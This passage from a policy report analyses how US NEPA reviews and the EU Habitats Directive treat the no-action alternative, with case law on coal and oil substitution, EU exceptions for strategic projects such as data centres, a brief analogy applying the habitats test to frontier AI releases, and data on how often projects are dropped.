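A buyers' response of 0.3 roughly matches the official high-cost forecast, in which a 52 percent rise in price accompanied a 16 percent fall in use. Substitution is perfect only if buyers ignore the price or other producers can expand as much as necessary without higher costs. Neither condition describes the coal market well, although substitution can still be high.

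The next step is to calculate the emissions avoided by leaving coal unburned. In the third row, a third of the mines' coal stays in the ground, which avoids about 127 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. But the power companies still have to replace the electricity that coal would have generated. If they generate all of it from gas, which emits very roughly half as much carbon dioxide as coal, the net saving is about 64 million tons a year. By comparison, burning all the mines' coal would emit 382 million tons a year, and the Bureau assumed that refusing the project would save nothing.

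Government models repeat this calculation for many fuels, regions and years. The modellers first forecast supply, demand and prices with the project. They then remove the project's output, and the model calculates the new prices at which supply equals demand. Comparing the two forecasts shows which other sources expand and how much consumption falls. The modellers multiply each change by the emissions per unit of that fuel. The result depends heavily on how strongly they assume supply and demand respond to price, which they usually estimate from past behaviour. It also depends on which producers and consumers they include.

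### Oil that foreign buyers would not burn

The EIS for the Liberty project, an artificial island from which the company Hilcorp wanted to drill for oil off the north coast of Alaska, was flawed because its list of buyers was incomplete. Hilcorp expected to extract about 120 million barrels over 15 to 20 years. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which oversees offshore drilling in federal waters, used a market model to compare emissions with and without the project. According to Judge Paez's opinion in *Center for Biological Diversity v. Bernhardt* (2020), the agency estimated that the project would cause emissions equivalent to 64.57 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, and that not drilling would cause 89.94 million. Leaving the oil in the ground therefore appeared to be worse for the climate by about 25 million tonnes.

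The agency explained that the substitute oil would come from countries with weaker environmental standards and that ships would have to carry it further. This is plausible, since a barrel from a distant, badly run oilfield can cause more emissions than one from Alaska. But the agency had assumed that foreign consumption would stay the same whether or not Hilcorp drilled. Without the project, the world oil price would be slightly higher and foreign buyers would burn less. The agency left the resulting reduction in emissions out of its total.

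Conservation groups also objected that the agency had used different methods for the two columns. It had added up the emissions from producing and burning Liberty's oil, but had used the market model to estimate the emissions from substitutes if Hilcorp did not drill. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this objection. The agency could have put zero in the no-action column and subtracted the substitutes' emissions from the project's. The project's total would then have been minus 25.37 million tonnes, and the difference between the options would have been the same.

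The omission of foreign buyers was more serious. The agency argued that Liberty was too small a part of the world market to have more than a negligible effect on prices and foreign consumption. But the formula for substitution does not include the size of the market. A small oilfield changes the world price very little, but that change affects an enormous number of barrels. If buyers account for a third of the total response, refusing Liberty reduces consumption by about 40 million barrels, which is negligible for the world but a third of the project's oil.

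Including foreign buyers might not have reversed the result. Burning a barrel of oil releases roughly 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so foreign consumption would have had to fall by about 59 million barrels to cancel the agency's 25-million-tonne gap. That is about half the oil in the field, and the fall would have had to be larger still if foreign buyers had burned other fuels instead.

The court did not decide which was better, but in December 2020 it held that the agency had to estimate the foreign emissions or explain thoroughly why it could not. The agency had said it lacked reliable information about consumption in other countries, but it had cited no evidence for this and had covered the subject in two pages of a 600-page EIS. The environmental groups had submitted studies showing that an estimate was possible. In one, the Stockholm Environment Institute had made a simple calculation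 from the agency's own published figures.

The agency dismissed such studies as simplistic. Paez replied that the agency's own model relied on strong assumptions, including nearly constant demand for oil and gas over 40 to 70 years and an unrestricted supply of foreign oil. The judges saw no reason to accept those assumptions and reject those needed to estimate foreign consumption. They also gave the agency less deference than usual because its expertise was in managing offshore energy, not in the economics of greenhouse gas emissions. They cancelled the project's approval, partly for this reason and partly because the government had not properly assessed the danger to polar bears.

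### What remains of these rulings

Both agencies would have a better chance of winning today, because judges must defer to them more under *Seven County*, and because the regulations that both appeals courts relied on are no longer in force. Briscoe cited the rule that an EIS must provide a clear basis for choosing among the options, and Paez cited the rules on indirect effects and missing information.

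The oil ruling is probably more vulnerable than the coal ruling. It required the agency to consider what foreign buyers would do with oil that might never come near Alaska, and an agency could now argue that this is too remote from the drilling. The coal ruling has a firmer basis because the court applied not only environmental regulations but also the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law under which judges can set aside arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025) lists grounds that courts still use, including an explanation that conflicts with the agency's own evidence or is too implausible to count as a difference of expert opinion. An unsupported claim of perfect substitution could still fail on either ground.

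These changes may encourage agencies to write less about substitution, because an agency that treats the burning of the fuel as outside the scope of its study may not need to forecast the market. An agency still needs some evidence if it bases its decision on a claim that refusal would make no difference.

The Council's draft template of April 2025 could also make substitution claims harder to challenge. According to Martin and Perls, agencies that follow it need not assess effects that would occur regardless of the proposed action. This is reasonable in principle, since an assessor should not count traffic growth as an effect of a bypass if it would have happened anyway. But to identify such effects, an official must forecast the future without the project, and for coal or oil that means estimating substitution.

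In the Wyoming case, the Bureau published its assumption in the comparison of alternatives, where opponents could find and dispute it. Under the template, an official who believed other mines would replace all the coal could treat the 382 million tons of carbon dioxide as inevitable and omit them. A careful official would exclude only the replaced share. If other mines replaced two-thirds of the coal, the emissions from the remaining third would still be an effect of the leases, minus the emissions from the energy buyers used instead.

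In some departments, assessors have to report the negative impacts of no action but not its benefits. For a project like Liberty, they could list the dirtier oil that would replace Liberty's as a harm of refusal and omit the fall in foreign consumption because it is a benefit. The comparison would have the same gap that the Ninth Circuit found in 2020, but the agency could now cite the 2023 amendment in its defence.

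## What must be shown under EU habitats law before a harmful project may proceed?

NEPA never requires an agency to drop a harmful project, but the EU's Habitats Directive of 1992 sometimes does. Article 6(3) requires authorities to refuse a project that might damage a protected site, and Article 6(4) sets out the exception.

The protected sites form a network called Natura 2000, which covers almost a fifth of the EU's land and part of its seas.

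### The duty to refuse

An authority first asks whether a project is likely to have a significant effect on a protected site, alone or together with other projects. If so, the project needs an "appropriate assessment", which is narrower than an ordinary environmental impact assessment because it deals only with the habitats and species that the site exists to protect. The developer normally supplies the study, and the authority checks it. The authority may then approve the project only if it is certain that the project will not harm the site's "integrity", meaning the ecological structure and processes that sustain those habitats and species.

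In a 2004 case about mechanical cockle fishing in the Dutch Wadden Sea, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the authority must refuse a project if any reasonable scientific doubt remains about whether it would harm the protected site. The European Commission's *Assessment of plans and projects in relation to Natura 2000 sites* (2021), which advises national authorities, says the assessment must contain "complete, precise and definitive findings".

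Under Article 6(3), a plausible harm to the site that nobody can estimate is therefore a reason to refuse the project. In the Alaskan oil case, by contrast, the agency said it had left out foreign consumption because it lacked reliable information.

Even a small loss of habitat can count as harm to a site's integrity. A planned bypass around Galway in Ireland would have destroyed about 1.5 of the site's roughly 270 hectares of limestone pavement, a rare habitat. The Irish planning board thought the site as a whole would be unharmed, but in *Sweetman* (2013) the Court of Justice held that the lasting and irreparable loss of part of such a habitat does harm a site's integrity. In this report's bypass example, the rerouted road would destroy two hectares of wetland, so it could also fail the integrity test if the site existed to protect that kind of wetland.

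A developer can pass this stage by changing the project to prevent the harm, but not by promising to compensate for it elsewhere. *Compensatory Measures in European Nature Conservation Law* (Van Hoorick, 2014) gives the example of a motorway that cuts through an animal population. A wildlife bridge over the road is mitigation, while a new habitat somewhere else is compensation. If authorities counted compensation at this stage, a developer could win approval for a bad design by offering a generous amount of it. The Court of Justice adopted the same distinction in a Dutch motorway case in 2014.

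### No alternative solution

A project that fails under Article 6(3) can still go ahead if there is no alternative solution, the project is necessary for "imperative reasons of overriding public interest", and the government compensates for the damage.

The leading case on alternatives concerned a motorway from Lisbon to the Algarve. Portugal had routed it through Castro Verde, a protected area for great bustards and other plains birds, despite a negative environmental study. In 2006 the Court of Justice ruled against Portugal because the government had not shown that there was no alternative. It had not properly examined routes outside the protected area. Portugal argued that the road had done little harm in practice, but the Court judged the decision by what the authorities could know when they made it.

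The European Commission cites this ruling to support the rule that an authority must establish the absence of alternatives before it considers the public interest. Winter argues for the reverse order in *Balancing Environmental Risks and Socio-Economic Benefits of Alternatives* (2012). He reasons that an authority cannot tell what counts as an alternative until it knows which public interest the project is meant to serve. German courts commonly start with the public interest, and the German text of the directive mentions it first.

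The dispute about sequence matters because whoever defines the aim largely decides which alternatives remain. Winter's example is Hamburg's plan to deepen the River Elbe for container ships with a draught of 14.5 metres. Dredging is the only option if the aim is to let deeper ships reach Hamburg. But if the aim is to keep goods moving and people employed, the ships could unload part of their cargo at a deep-water port on the coast and continue up the river with a lighter load. Winter thinks the directive requires authorities to consider this option. German courts have generally used the developer's aim instead, and have held that an option amounting to a different project is not an alternative. Germany's Federal Administrative Court largely upheld the Elbe plan in 2017, and dredging began in 2019.

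The European Commission's position is closer to Winter's. It advises authorities to describe the aim of a hydropower dam as producing a certain amount of renewable energy, so that wind and solar power count as alternatives. It also wants them to compare the options' ecological effects before considering cost, which cannot be the only reason for rejecting an option. In the bypass example, the extra $30 million would not by itself rule out the rerouted road. If that road were feasible, the town would have to give up the direct route, and the rerouted road would still need its own exception.

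English officials have allowed a narrower search for alternatives. *Habitats & Wild Birds Directives* (2012), from the British environment department, Defra, summarises responses to the department's draft guidance. The directive still bound the United Kingdom at the time. The draft suggested that the alternatives to an offshore wind farm might be limited to other offshore wind farms. Some respondents found this too restrictive, and the department reworded the passage to let authorities judge what was reasonable. It added that the alternatives to flood defences around a village would very probably not include moving the villagers.

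### What happens to the zero option

The European Commission calls it "crucial" to consider the zero option, or no-action alternative, because it is the baseline for comparing the other alternatives. But in the three cases the Commission uses as examples, the authorities considered it only briefly.

| Project | What it would harm | Finding on the zero option | Public interest claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
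| Deeper shipping channel in the River Main, Germany | About 1.6 hectares of two protected habitats | It showed how important the shipping aims were | Removing a 30-kilometre bottleneck on a European trade route |
| Railway between Stuttgart and Bad Cannstatt, Germany | Trees that house the rare hermit beetle | It would not link the two stations or renovate a bridge | Better regional and long-distance trains |
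| New port at Granadilla, Tenerife | Sites for loggerhead turtles and coastal dunes | The existing port could not handle the expected traffic | Less congestion, economic growth and new container business |

In Stuttgart, the zero option was bound to be rejected because the aim was to link two stations and renovate a bridge, and doing nothing would achieve neither. The Granadilla finding is more informative because it depends on a forecast of shipping traffic, which an opponent could check.

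In England, Defra received complaints that its sentence on doing nothing was unclear, and agreed to expand it. The final guidance treated doing nothing as a useful baseline that could help officials understand why a project was needed. It would not normally count as an alternative, because it would not deliver the proposal's objective. This guidance is more candid than the Commission's wording and probably describes what most authorities do.

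However, an authority that rejects doing nothing as an alternative has not yet decided that the project may go ahead. Winter points out that people use "zero alternative" for several situations: the project serves no public interest, the public interest can be achieved without it, or a less harmful project is available. In each case the authority must refuse the project, and the site stays as it is. He would prefer to drop the term and ask whether the project is permissible. On his account, the case for doing nothing is strongest when the authority asks whether anybody needs the project.

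### Imperative, overriding and public

The directive does not define "imperative reasons of overriding public interest". The European Commission explains the phrase word by word, and each word rules out some reasons for a project.

A reason is imperative if the project serves an essential interest. English officials first proposed to define "imperative" as "necessary". After environmental groups objected, Defra changed the definition to "essential (whether urgent or otherwise)".

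A reason is overriding if it outweighs the harm to the particular site, so an authority cannot judge this from the project alone. The same port might meet this test if it would harm a common habitat, but not if it would harm one of the last places where a species breeds.

The interest must also be public. A private company can carry out the project, but its profits do not count as a public interest. Winter would accept a profitable business as a public interest if it created many jobs, but not a largely automated gas terminal whose main public benefit was tax revenue.

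The Court of Justice considered private projects in *Solvay* (2012), a Belgian case. The regional parliament of Wallonia had passed a decree confirming permits for several developments, including a company's management centre. The Court said that works to house or expand a business meet the public-interest test only in exceptional circumstances, and that merely building a management centre did not meet it. A private project can qualify if no alternative exists and the project really does serve an overriding public interest because of its nature and its economic and social context.

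The test is stricter for sites with "priority" habitats or species, which are those in danger of disappearing and for which the EU has a particular responsibility. If a project would affect them, a government can justify it only by human health, public safety or environmental benefits of primary importance, unless it first obtains the European Commission's opinion on other reasons, including economic ones. The opinion is not binding, but the Commission could take a government that ignored it to court.

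In the bypass example, the town could argue that reducing traffic noise protects human health. If it instead justified the road by shorter journeys or more trade, and the road affected a priority habitat, it would have to consult the Commission.

The Court applied both levels of the test in a 2019 ruling on two old nuclear reactors at Doel, near Antwerp, close to protected sites on the River Scheldt. Belgium had passed a law extending the reactors' working lives by ten years without first assessing the environmental effects. The Court held that Belgium should have assessed those effects before adopting the law. It accepted that keeping the electricity supply secure at all times is an imperative reason of overriding public interest. But if the extension affected priority habitats or species, Belgium could justify it on public safety grounds only if it was needed to avert a "genuine and serious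 threat" that the supply would fail.

The Court also said that a national court could leave the law in force temporarily if switching the reactors off posed a danger that Belgium could not deal with in another way, such as by importing electricity. Belgium's Constitutional Court annulled the law in 2020 but kept it in effect until the end of 2022, so the reactors kept running while the government completed the missing assessment.

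### Compensation

Finally, the government must take every compensatory measure needed to protect the "overall coherence" of the Natura 2000 network. Van Hoorick shows that this means replacing like with like, such as lost dry heath with new dry heath. The new habitat must also serve the same part of the species' range. In principle it should be working by the time the damage occurs, though the Commission accepts that this is impossible for a forest that takes decades to grow. In some later opinions, including the one on Granadilla, the Commission wanted the compensation finished before the damaging work began.

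Compensating for a project's harm can be expensive. For the La Breña reservoir, the Spanish government proposed compensation worth more than €28 million. The main measure was to acquire 15 estates with more than 2,100 hectares of land and turn them into habitat for the Iberian lynx. Van Hoorick argues that such expenses are part of the project's cost, and that a developer who finds them too high should look for a less harmful project.

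The Commission considers it highly unlikely that compensation can fully restore habitats and species to their earlier condition, which is one reason to consider compensation last. Defra told English authorities that they cannot grant an exception if adequate compensation is impossible.

### Do economic reasons pass too easily?

Nobody publishes a reliable count of how often the exception is used. Governments must tell the Commission what compensation they adopt, but they need its opinion only when they rely on economic or similar reasons to justify harming a priority habitat or species. Van Hoorick counted 20 of these opinions between the first in 1995 and March 2014. The Commission therefore issued about one a year, and it has very rarely objected.

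Critics see this as evidence that the test is weak. Winter cites the environmental lawyer Ludwig Krämer, who criticised the Commission for too easily accepting economic interests as public, imperative and overriding. One of the Commission's early opinions concerned the Mühlenberger Loch, a tidal bay in Hamburg that the city wanted to partly fill in so that Airbus could extend its aircraft factory. The Commission accepted the project in 2000, although it could not fully judge whether the compensation would work.

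A defender can reply that the directive expressly allows social and economic reasons, and that governments are unlikely to submit projects they expect the Commission to reject. By the time a case reaches the Commission, officials may have changed the route, reduced the damage and bought land to compensate for the rest. Weaker proposals drop out earlier, and Defra expected only a small minority of English proposals to reach this stage, because most of the others would already have been approved or withdrawn.

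The small number of objections is therefore poor evidence of leniency, but some of the reasons the Commission accepted support the critics. Under the Commission's own guidance, the test is for projects that prove "indispensable". In the Granadilla case, the accepted reasons included a sound rate of return and the chance of attracting international container traffic. Relief for a congested port may well be indispensable to an island, but a chance to win business from other ports is much harder to describe that way. Winter makes the same point about Hamburg, whose gains would partly be its competitors' losses, so only the net gain should count from the public's point of view.

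### Presumptions for favoured industries

Since 2022, the EU has also decided the public-interest question in advance for some industries. An emergency regulation, adopted during the energy crisis after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, required authorities to presume that renewable energy projects were in the overriding public interest and served public health and safety. A 2023 directive extended the presumption until the EU achieves climate neutrality. According to *Reckless Risk-taking*, a critical analysis by the environmental law group ClientEarth, similar arrangements followed for clean technology factories and for mines and plants that supply critical raw materials.

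The mention of health and safety means that a wind farm qualifies under the short list of acceptable reasons for harming priority habitats, so a government does not need to ask for the Commission's opinion. But the presumption applies to only one of the three conditions. The European Commission noted in 2021 that an authority must still examine alternatives even when a law has already declared an investment to be in the overriding public interest.

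In December 2025, the European Commission proposed to extend this treatment to other "strategic" projects. Its *Proposal for a Regulation on speeding-up environmental assessments* (2025) mentions data centres and "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres for developing AI models. Apart from affordable and social housing projects, which the Commission could designate itself, the operative text covers only projects that another EU law defines as strategic and that contribute to resilience and to either decarbonisation or resource efficiency. Under an annex, the *Toolbox for strategic sectors or categories* (2025), such projects "shall" count as being of public interest, and "may" count as being of overriding public interest and as serving public health and safety. All the Habitats Directive's other conditions still apply.

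In June 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), under which each government would designate acceleration zones for data centres. Every data centre project in a zone would count as strategic and benefit from the toolbox. Later that month, according to the briefing *Call for caution* (2026), governments negotiating the 2025 proposal considered a compromise that named data centres, AI factories and supercomputers directly. The briefing urges them to reject it.

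Agence Europe's *MEPs seek to improve proposal on assessments required for granting permits* reports that Emma Wiesner, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the 2025 proposal, wants to delete the whole article on strategic projects. A senior official replied that speeding up every project equally would be unrealistic and would endanger the truly strategic ones. *Better, faster, stronger* (2026), a paper from the environmental group ECOS, supports the deletion. Some politicians prefer to limit the favourable treatment to clean energy. Euronews (2026) reports that Niels Fuglsang, who leads the Parliament's work on a related permit law, supports a broader use of overriding public interest for renewables. Governments were still considering the 2025 proposal in September 2026.

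ClientEarth finds it hard to see how profit-making technology businesses serve public health or safety. It accepts that some projects, such as those needed for a secure energy supply, will nearly always be in the overriding public interest, but argues that authorities should still judge each one on its facts. EEB, a federation of environmental groups, puts the objection more bluntly in *Free-pass for polluters* (2026): "If everyone gets the exception, we have no rules".

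The case for a presumption is stronger for wind farms than for data centres. Wind farms displace fossil fuels that damage the climate and people's lungs, so their link with health and the environment is fairly direct. A data centre may run hospital software or an advertising business, and a label for the whole industry covers both. A developer can also often build a data centre elsewhere, so authorities that take the alternatives condition seriously should seldom need to let one damage a protected site. These proposals concern a building's effects on nature, not whether the models trained inside it are in the public interest.

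### What the test would ask of an AI developer

To apply this test to frontier models, a legislator would first need an equivalent of the protected site. Ecologists can assess a site's integrity because they know which habitats and species it is meant to protect. For AI, the equivalent might be a short list of outcomes that no model may make appreciably more likely, such as a pandemic or the collapse of a country's electricity supply.

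The developer would then have to show beyond reasonable doubt that its model could not contribute to such an outcome. This is much harder than reporting that tests found no problem, because a model that fails to help design a dangerous virus in a hundred attempts might still help somebody with better tools or more patience. A developer could perhaps meet the standard for a small model that closely resembles older ones, but probably not for the most capable models, which would then need the exception.

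The developer would also bear the burden of proof under the exception because, as Winter argues, it departs from the normal rule. A public authority would have to make the decision, whereas a company that assesses its own model decides on its own application.

Whether the alternatives condition was met would depend on how the authority described the model's purpose. If the purpose was to release this particular model, the only alternatives would be different ways of releasing it. A broader purpose, such as helping scientists find new medicines, would let the authority consider an existing model, a more specialised one, or access for approved laboratories only. If one of these would serve that purpose with less risk, the developer could not release the model to everybody.

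The company's revenue and its lead over competitors would not count as public interests. Under *Solvay*, expanding a business is rarely enough, even if the business is useful. Better medical research or a government's need to defend its computer networks could count, but the developer would need evidence that this model would deliver the benefit. As with Hamburg's port, customers who merely switched from a rival would add little public benefit. The same reasoning limits the case for refusing the project, because a rival that can supply the same benefits may also create the same risks.

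Compensation is the hardest requirement to apply to AI. Habitats law requires a replacement of the same kind, preferably before the damage occurs, but nothing can replace people who die in a pandemic. A developer might pay for vaccines or repair vulnerable software before releasing a model, but these measures reduce the harm, so they are mitigation rather than compensation. If legislators also copied the English rule that allows no exception without adequate compensation, a developer that could not rule out a catastrophe could never release its model, however great the benefits.

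They could avoid this result by requiring insurance instead. Insurance would work reasonably well for fraud or damaged computer systems, where money can make up for much of the loss. But no insurer could cover the claims after a catastrophe that killed millions, and many of the victims would have nobody left to file a claim for them.

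## How often does an assessment end with the project being dropped?

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often US agencies choose no action at the end of an environmental impact statement. The available studies suggest that agencies change projects much more often than they refuse them. An unknown number of other projects are scaled back or dropped before any agency makes a decision.

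The government's figures do not show how often an assessment ends with the project being dropped. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) covers 1,903 final statements, and agencies had signed a record of decision for 1,768 of them by the end of November 2024. Some of the other 135 reviews had only just finished, so they cannot all be counted as dropped projects. The 1,768 can include decisions not to proceed, because an agency that chooses no action also signs a record of decision. The Council also left out statements that it knew agencies had withdrawn or cancelled, and before 2024 its regulations did not require agencies to announce withdrawals.

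A newer collection from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory holds more than 120,000 documents from about 60,000 reviews. Zapatka and Landau (2026), in *NEPA by the Numbers*, used it to study energy projects for the Clean Air Task Force, a group that promotes low-carbon energy. Their first results cover the type, speed and length of reviews. They say that public data on how NEPA affects project outcomes has historically been limited. The collection also has large gaps for several agencies, including the Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers.

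### Refusals and other endings

Some assessments do end in a formal refusal. The town of King Cove in Alaska has long wanted a road through the Izembek wildlife refuge to the airport at Cold Bay. Wilderness Watch (2025), a group that opposes the road, recounts that the Secretary of the Interior rejected it after a 2013 analysis, citing harm to the refuge and the agency's legal duties. The department later reopened the question, and in October 2025 it agreed to a land exchange that would allow the road. The Bureau of Land Management also chose no action in June 2024 for the Ambler Road, a 211-mile route to mineral deposits in northern Alaska. President Trump reversed that decision in October 2025.

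A later government can reverse a refusal fairly easily, as both cases show, while a road through a refuge is hard to undo. A count of refusals would therefore also need to record how long each one lasted.

Most projects that fail do so at another stage, where a count of records of decision would miss them.

| When the project ends or shrinks | What happens | How a count of records of decision treats it |
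|---|---|---|
| Before an application | A planner drops or reduces an idea that would face a hard review | Misses it |
| During the review | The sponsor withdraws or redesigns the project | Misses a withdrawal; counts a redesign as an approval |
| At the decision | The agency chooses no action | Counts it as a refusal |
| After approval | Money runs out, a court intervenes or the sponsor loses interest | Counts it as an approval |

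Resources for the Future's *How Long Does It Take?* gives some idea of the last group. It examined 32 large solar projects and 16 wind projects that completed an EIS between 2009 and 2023. Seven of the solar projects and two of the wind projects had ended by December 2023, almost one in five. But a project can fail after its review for reasons unrelated to the environment. The first developers of the Blythe solar plant in California went bankrupt in 2011, a year after they won approval. NextEra Energy bought the project, switched to a different solar technology and reduced the area it would cover. The government approved the new version in 2014 after a second EIS.

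The same study found that environmental and tribal concerns led to smaller designs for four of the solar projects. It excluded projects that never reached a record of decision, so it cannot show how many developers gave up during the review.

The effects on projects that nobody has yet proposed are harder still to measure. *US Forest Service Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act* (Fleischman, Struthers and colleagues, 2020) cites research by Stern and colleagues, who found that planners made their plans less ambitious to prevent lawsuits. A planner might remove the most damaging part of a logging project, or give up useful work that somebody was likely to challenge.

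### How much assessments change projects

Kaiser (2006), in *The national environmental policy act's influence on USDA forest service decision-making, 1974–1996*, studied 118 logging projects whose assessments considered 568 alternatives. Every assessment included a no-action alternative. The Forest Service chose its original proposal for 45 percent of the projects. The share was 59 percent for the 75 projects with shorter environmental assessments, but only 21 percent for the 43 with full environmental impact statements.

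The Service abandoned its first proposal four times out of five, but that figure may overstate how much it learned from its assessments. On average, the chosen plan included only about 8 percent less timber than first proposed. Kaiser argues that the Service had learned to propose heavy logging first and then settle for roughly what it wanted. The proposals averaged 89 percent of the largest harvest among the alternatives, and the final choices averaged 80 percent. Some of the changes did matter, since the chosen plans favoured less intensive logging and disturbed fewer roadless areas.

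Kaiser's figures also show that no action was sometimes temporary. Members of the public appealed against 54 of the projects, and the Service lost about 17 of those appeals. It then either dropped the project or prepared a new assessment, and the forest stayed as it was in the meantime, often for at least a year.

A broader study by Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues, *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment* (2025), gives a more favourable picture. It examined 108 impact statements from a 22-year period. Agencies changed the alternatives in 78 of them and credited public comments for 69 of those changes. They changed the plans for reducing harm in 45 cases and credited the public every time. They selected a new preferred alternative in 21 of 104 cases, though the abstract also gives 11 percent for such switches, which is hard to reconcile with the 21. A new preferred alternative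 may still be a version of the project. Agencies also have an incentive to say they listened, so they probably overstate the public's influence somewhat.

In *How does stakeholder involvement affect environmental impact assessment?*, Ulibarri, Scott and Perez-Figueroa (2019) used software to sort the sentences in 27 statements on water and energy projects in California into seven subjects, such as habitat, air and climate change. The share of text on each subject was much the same in the draft and final versions. This is compatible with the finding that agencies alter their plans, because a company could move a pipeline to protect nesting birds without changing the proportion of sentences about wildlife.

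There is little evidence from other countries, although Ulibarri and colleagues note that 191 countries had assessment rules or had signed an international agreement on them by 2011. They knew of only one study that tested whether impact statements affected regulators' decisions. In that study, Hansen and colleagues (2013) found that the document had little influence on those decisions but the working group formed to prepare it influenced them. There is also no reliable count for the EU's habitats exception.

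None of these studies compared assessed projects with similar ones that were not assessed. They can show that a plan changed during a review, but the sponsor might have made some of the same changes anyway as engineers learned more about the site.

### How the purpose decides the result

Agencies rarely choose the no-action alternative, mainly because of the statement of purpose and need. If the purpose is to build a four-lane road, doing nothing fails by definition, however well the assessors describe its advantages.

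Courts have disagreed about how far an agency may adopt the applicant's purpose. *Citizens Against Burlington v. Busey* (1991) concerned a plan to expand the airport at Toledo, Ohio, so that a freight company could move its hub there from Fort Wayne, Indiana. The Federal Aviation Administration studied only two options in detail, approving the expansion and not approving it. Residents near the airport wanted the agency to consider other places for the hub.

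The federal appeals court in Washington sided with the agency. Judge Clarence Thomas, who joined the Supreme Court later that year, wrote that officials should consider the applicant's goals and what Congress wanted. Toledo's port authority wanted a hub in Toledo, so he did not consider a hub in another city a real alternative. But he also wrote that an agency may not define its aim so narrowly that only one option could meet it, because that would make the EIS "a foreordained formality". Judge James Buckley dissented on this point because he thought the agency should have examined other locations itself instead of accepting the applicant's choice.

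The appeals court for Illinois and neighbouring states was stricter in *Simmons v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* (1997). The city of Marion wanted to dam a creek and build a reservoir to supply itself and a nearby water district. The Corps accepted that the purpose was to supply both from a single source, so it did not study separate sources. The court cancelled the permit, ruling that the Corps should have asked whether a single source was necessary. It warned that an agency could evade the law by adopting "a purpose so slender" that it eliminated the competing options.

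The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Toledo's port authority would gain nothing from a freight hub in Indiana, so the location was part of what it wanted. The people of Marion needed water, and it made little difference to them whether their neighbours used the same reservoir. In both cases, a court could accept the applicant's underlying need without treating its preferred method as part of that need. But the line between need and method is not always clear, because the nation's need for air freight did not depend on Toledo having the hub.

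Defining a project's purpose more widely mainly favours less harmful projects, and only sometimes favours taking no action. In the bypass example, if the aim is to reduce traffic noise, the town must consider a night-time ban on lorries or a quieter road surface. Doing nothing still fails, because traffic noise would affect 900 homes in 2040. It becomes a serious option only if somebody shows that the need is exaggerated, for instance because the traffic forecast is too high.

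In 2025 the Supreme Court told courts to defer to agencies, which probably makes the approach in *Busey* safer for agencies to use. A judge can still object if an agency defines a project's purpose absurdly narrowly, but officials now have more room to argue that their definition is reasonable.

### Other reasons that projects go ahead

Officials sometimes believe they have no power to refuse a project. Perpetua Resources plans to mine gold and antimony at Stibnite in Idaho, where earlier miners left pollution behind. According to Idaho Rivers United, which campaigns against the mine, the Forest Service named no action as the environmentally preferable alternative. No action would lose the stream restoration that the company had promised, but it would also avoid disturbing new land. But the Service believed that the General Mining Law of 1872 prevented it from rejecting the plan, and it approved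 the mine in January 2025.

On that view, only Congress could act on the finding, by changing the mining law.

Early spending also favours a project. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), the Supreme Court held that an agency does not need a finished EIS until it makes a recommendation or report on a proposal. Phipps (1977), in *Action Forcing Under NEPA*, objected that this let officials commit large amounts of money and staff time before they started the study. Judge Wright had described the same danger in the Calvert Cliffs case.

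Part of this effect is psychological, since officials dislike admitting they have wasted money. But early spending also changes the comparison. Suppose the town has already spent $30 million on its $80 million bypass. Finishing the road now costs only another $50 million, so abandoning it saves less than it would have at the start. An official who ignores the $30 million, as economists recommend, could still reasonably decide to finish a road that was a mistake to begin.

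The applicant may also write the assessment under the agency's supervision, which Congress expressly allowed in 2023. The Department of the Interior's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Final Rule* (2026) states that applicants must disclose financial interests and submit a statement of professional integrity, and that the department's bureaus remain responsible for the accuracy, scope and content of the document. Such safeguards have not always had much effect on a project. In *Busey*, the court found that the airport's consultant had not signed the required declaration of interests. It told the agency to obtain one but let the approval stand.

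An applicant usually knows more about its project than the agency does, and may be able to finish the study sooner. But it could also make the no-action alternative look worse without writing anything false, by choosing a pessimistic forecast of the future without the project or emphasising the jobs that would be lost if the project were refused. An official who checks each figure in the study may not notice what has been left out.

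### Time, money and lawsuits

The final impact statements that agencies published in 2024 took a median of 2.2 years, down from 3.6 years in 2019, according to the Council on Environmental Quality. Agencies completed 41 percent of the 2024 statements within two years, which is now the legal limit for most statements.

*2024 Annual NEPA Report* (Nicholson, 2025) gives a median of 2.8 years and an average of 4.4 years for the same year. These figures are higher partly because they include supplementary statements, which the Council leaves out. The average is far above the median because a few reviews lasted much longer than the rest.

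Both sets of figures start with the notice of intent and exclude the earlier preparation and later construction. Resources for the Future found that solar projects took an average of 27 months from that notice to the record of decision. None of the 16 surviving projects with complete records reached full operation within five years of the first federal step. Developers also had to prepare applications, connect to the grid and build the plant. Cutting a year from the formal review would help them, but by less than headlines about decade-long projects imply.

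The Department of the Interior does not normally track what it spends on environmental impact statements, but it found a median cost of $1.89 million, in 2025 dollars, for 52 of its statements from 2019 to 2023. Delay can cost far more. The department repeats a 2015 estimate from the advocacy group Common Good that a six-year delay to public projects costs the country more than $3.7 trillion. That figure is a poor guide to the cost of NEPA, because the typical EIS takes less than three years and some of the delay has other causes.

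Lawsuits are very rare across all federal actions but quite common among large projects. The Congressional Research Service reports that more than 100,000 federal actions a year are subject to NEPA and that people have historically challenged fewer than 1 percent in court. But about 95 percent of those actions qualify for exclusions, which cover work such as routine maintenance that few people would sue over. Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson of Stanford University looked at 355 large energy and transport projects that completed an EIS between 2010 and 2018, and found that 28 percent had faced a lawsuit.

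Agencies usually win in court. Nicholson counted 26 substantive NEPA rulings by federal appeals courts in 2024. Agencies won 19 outright and lost three, three were mixed, and the breakdown doesn't account for the remaining one. Even a case that the agency wins can delay a project, because lenders may refuse to fund construction while a judge could still cancel the permit.

### The argument over permitting reform

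Reformers argue that these delays now prevent the country from building things it needs, including clean energy. *The Price of Speed* (Xuereb, 2026) connects their recent success with the "abundance" movement. The journalist Derek Thompson popularised the term in a 2022 article, and in a 2025 book he and Ezra Klein blamed policies from the 1970s for shortages of housing and energy. In May 2025, more than 30 members of Congress from both parties formed a group to promote faster building. California has since exempted many urban housing projects from its own environmental assessment law.

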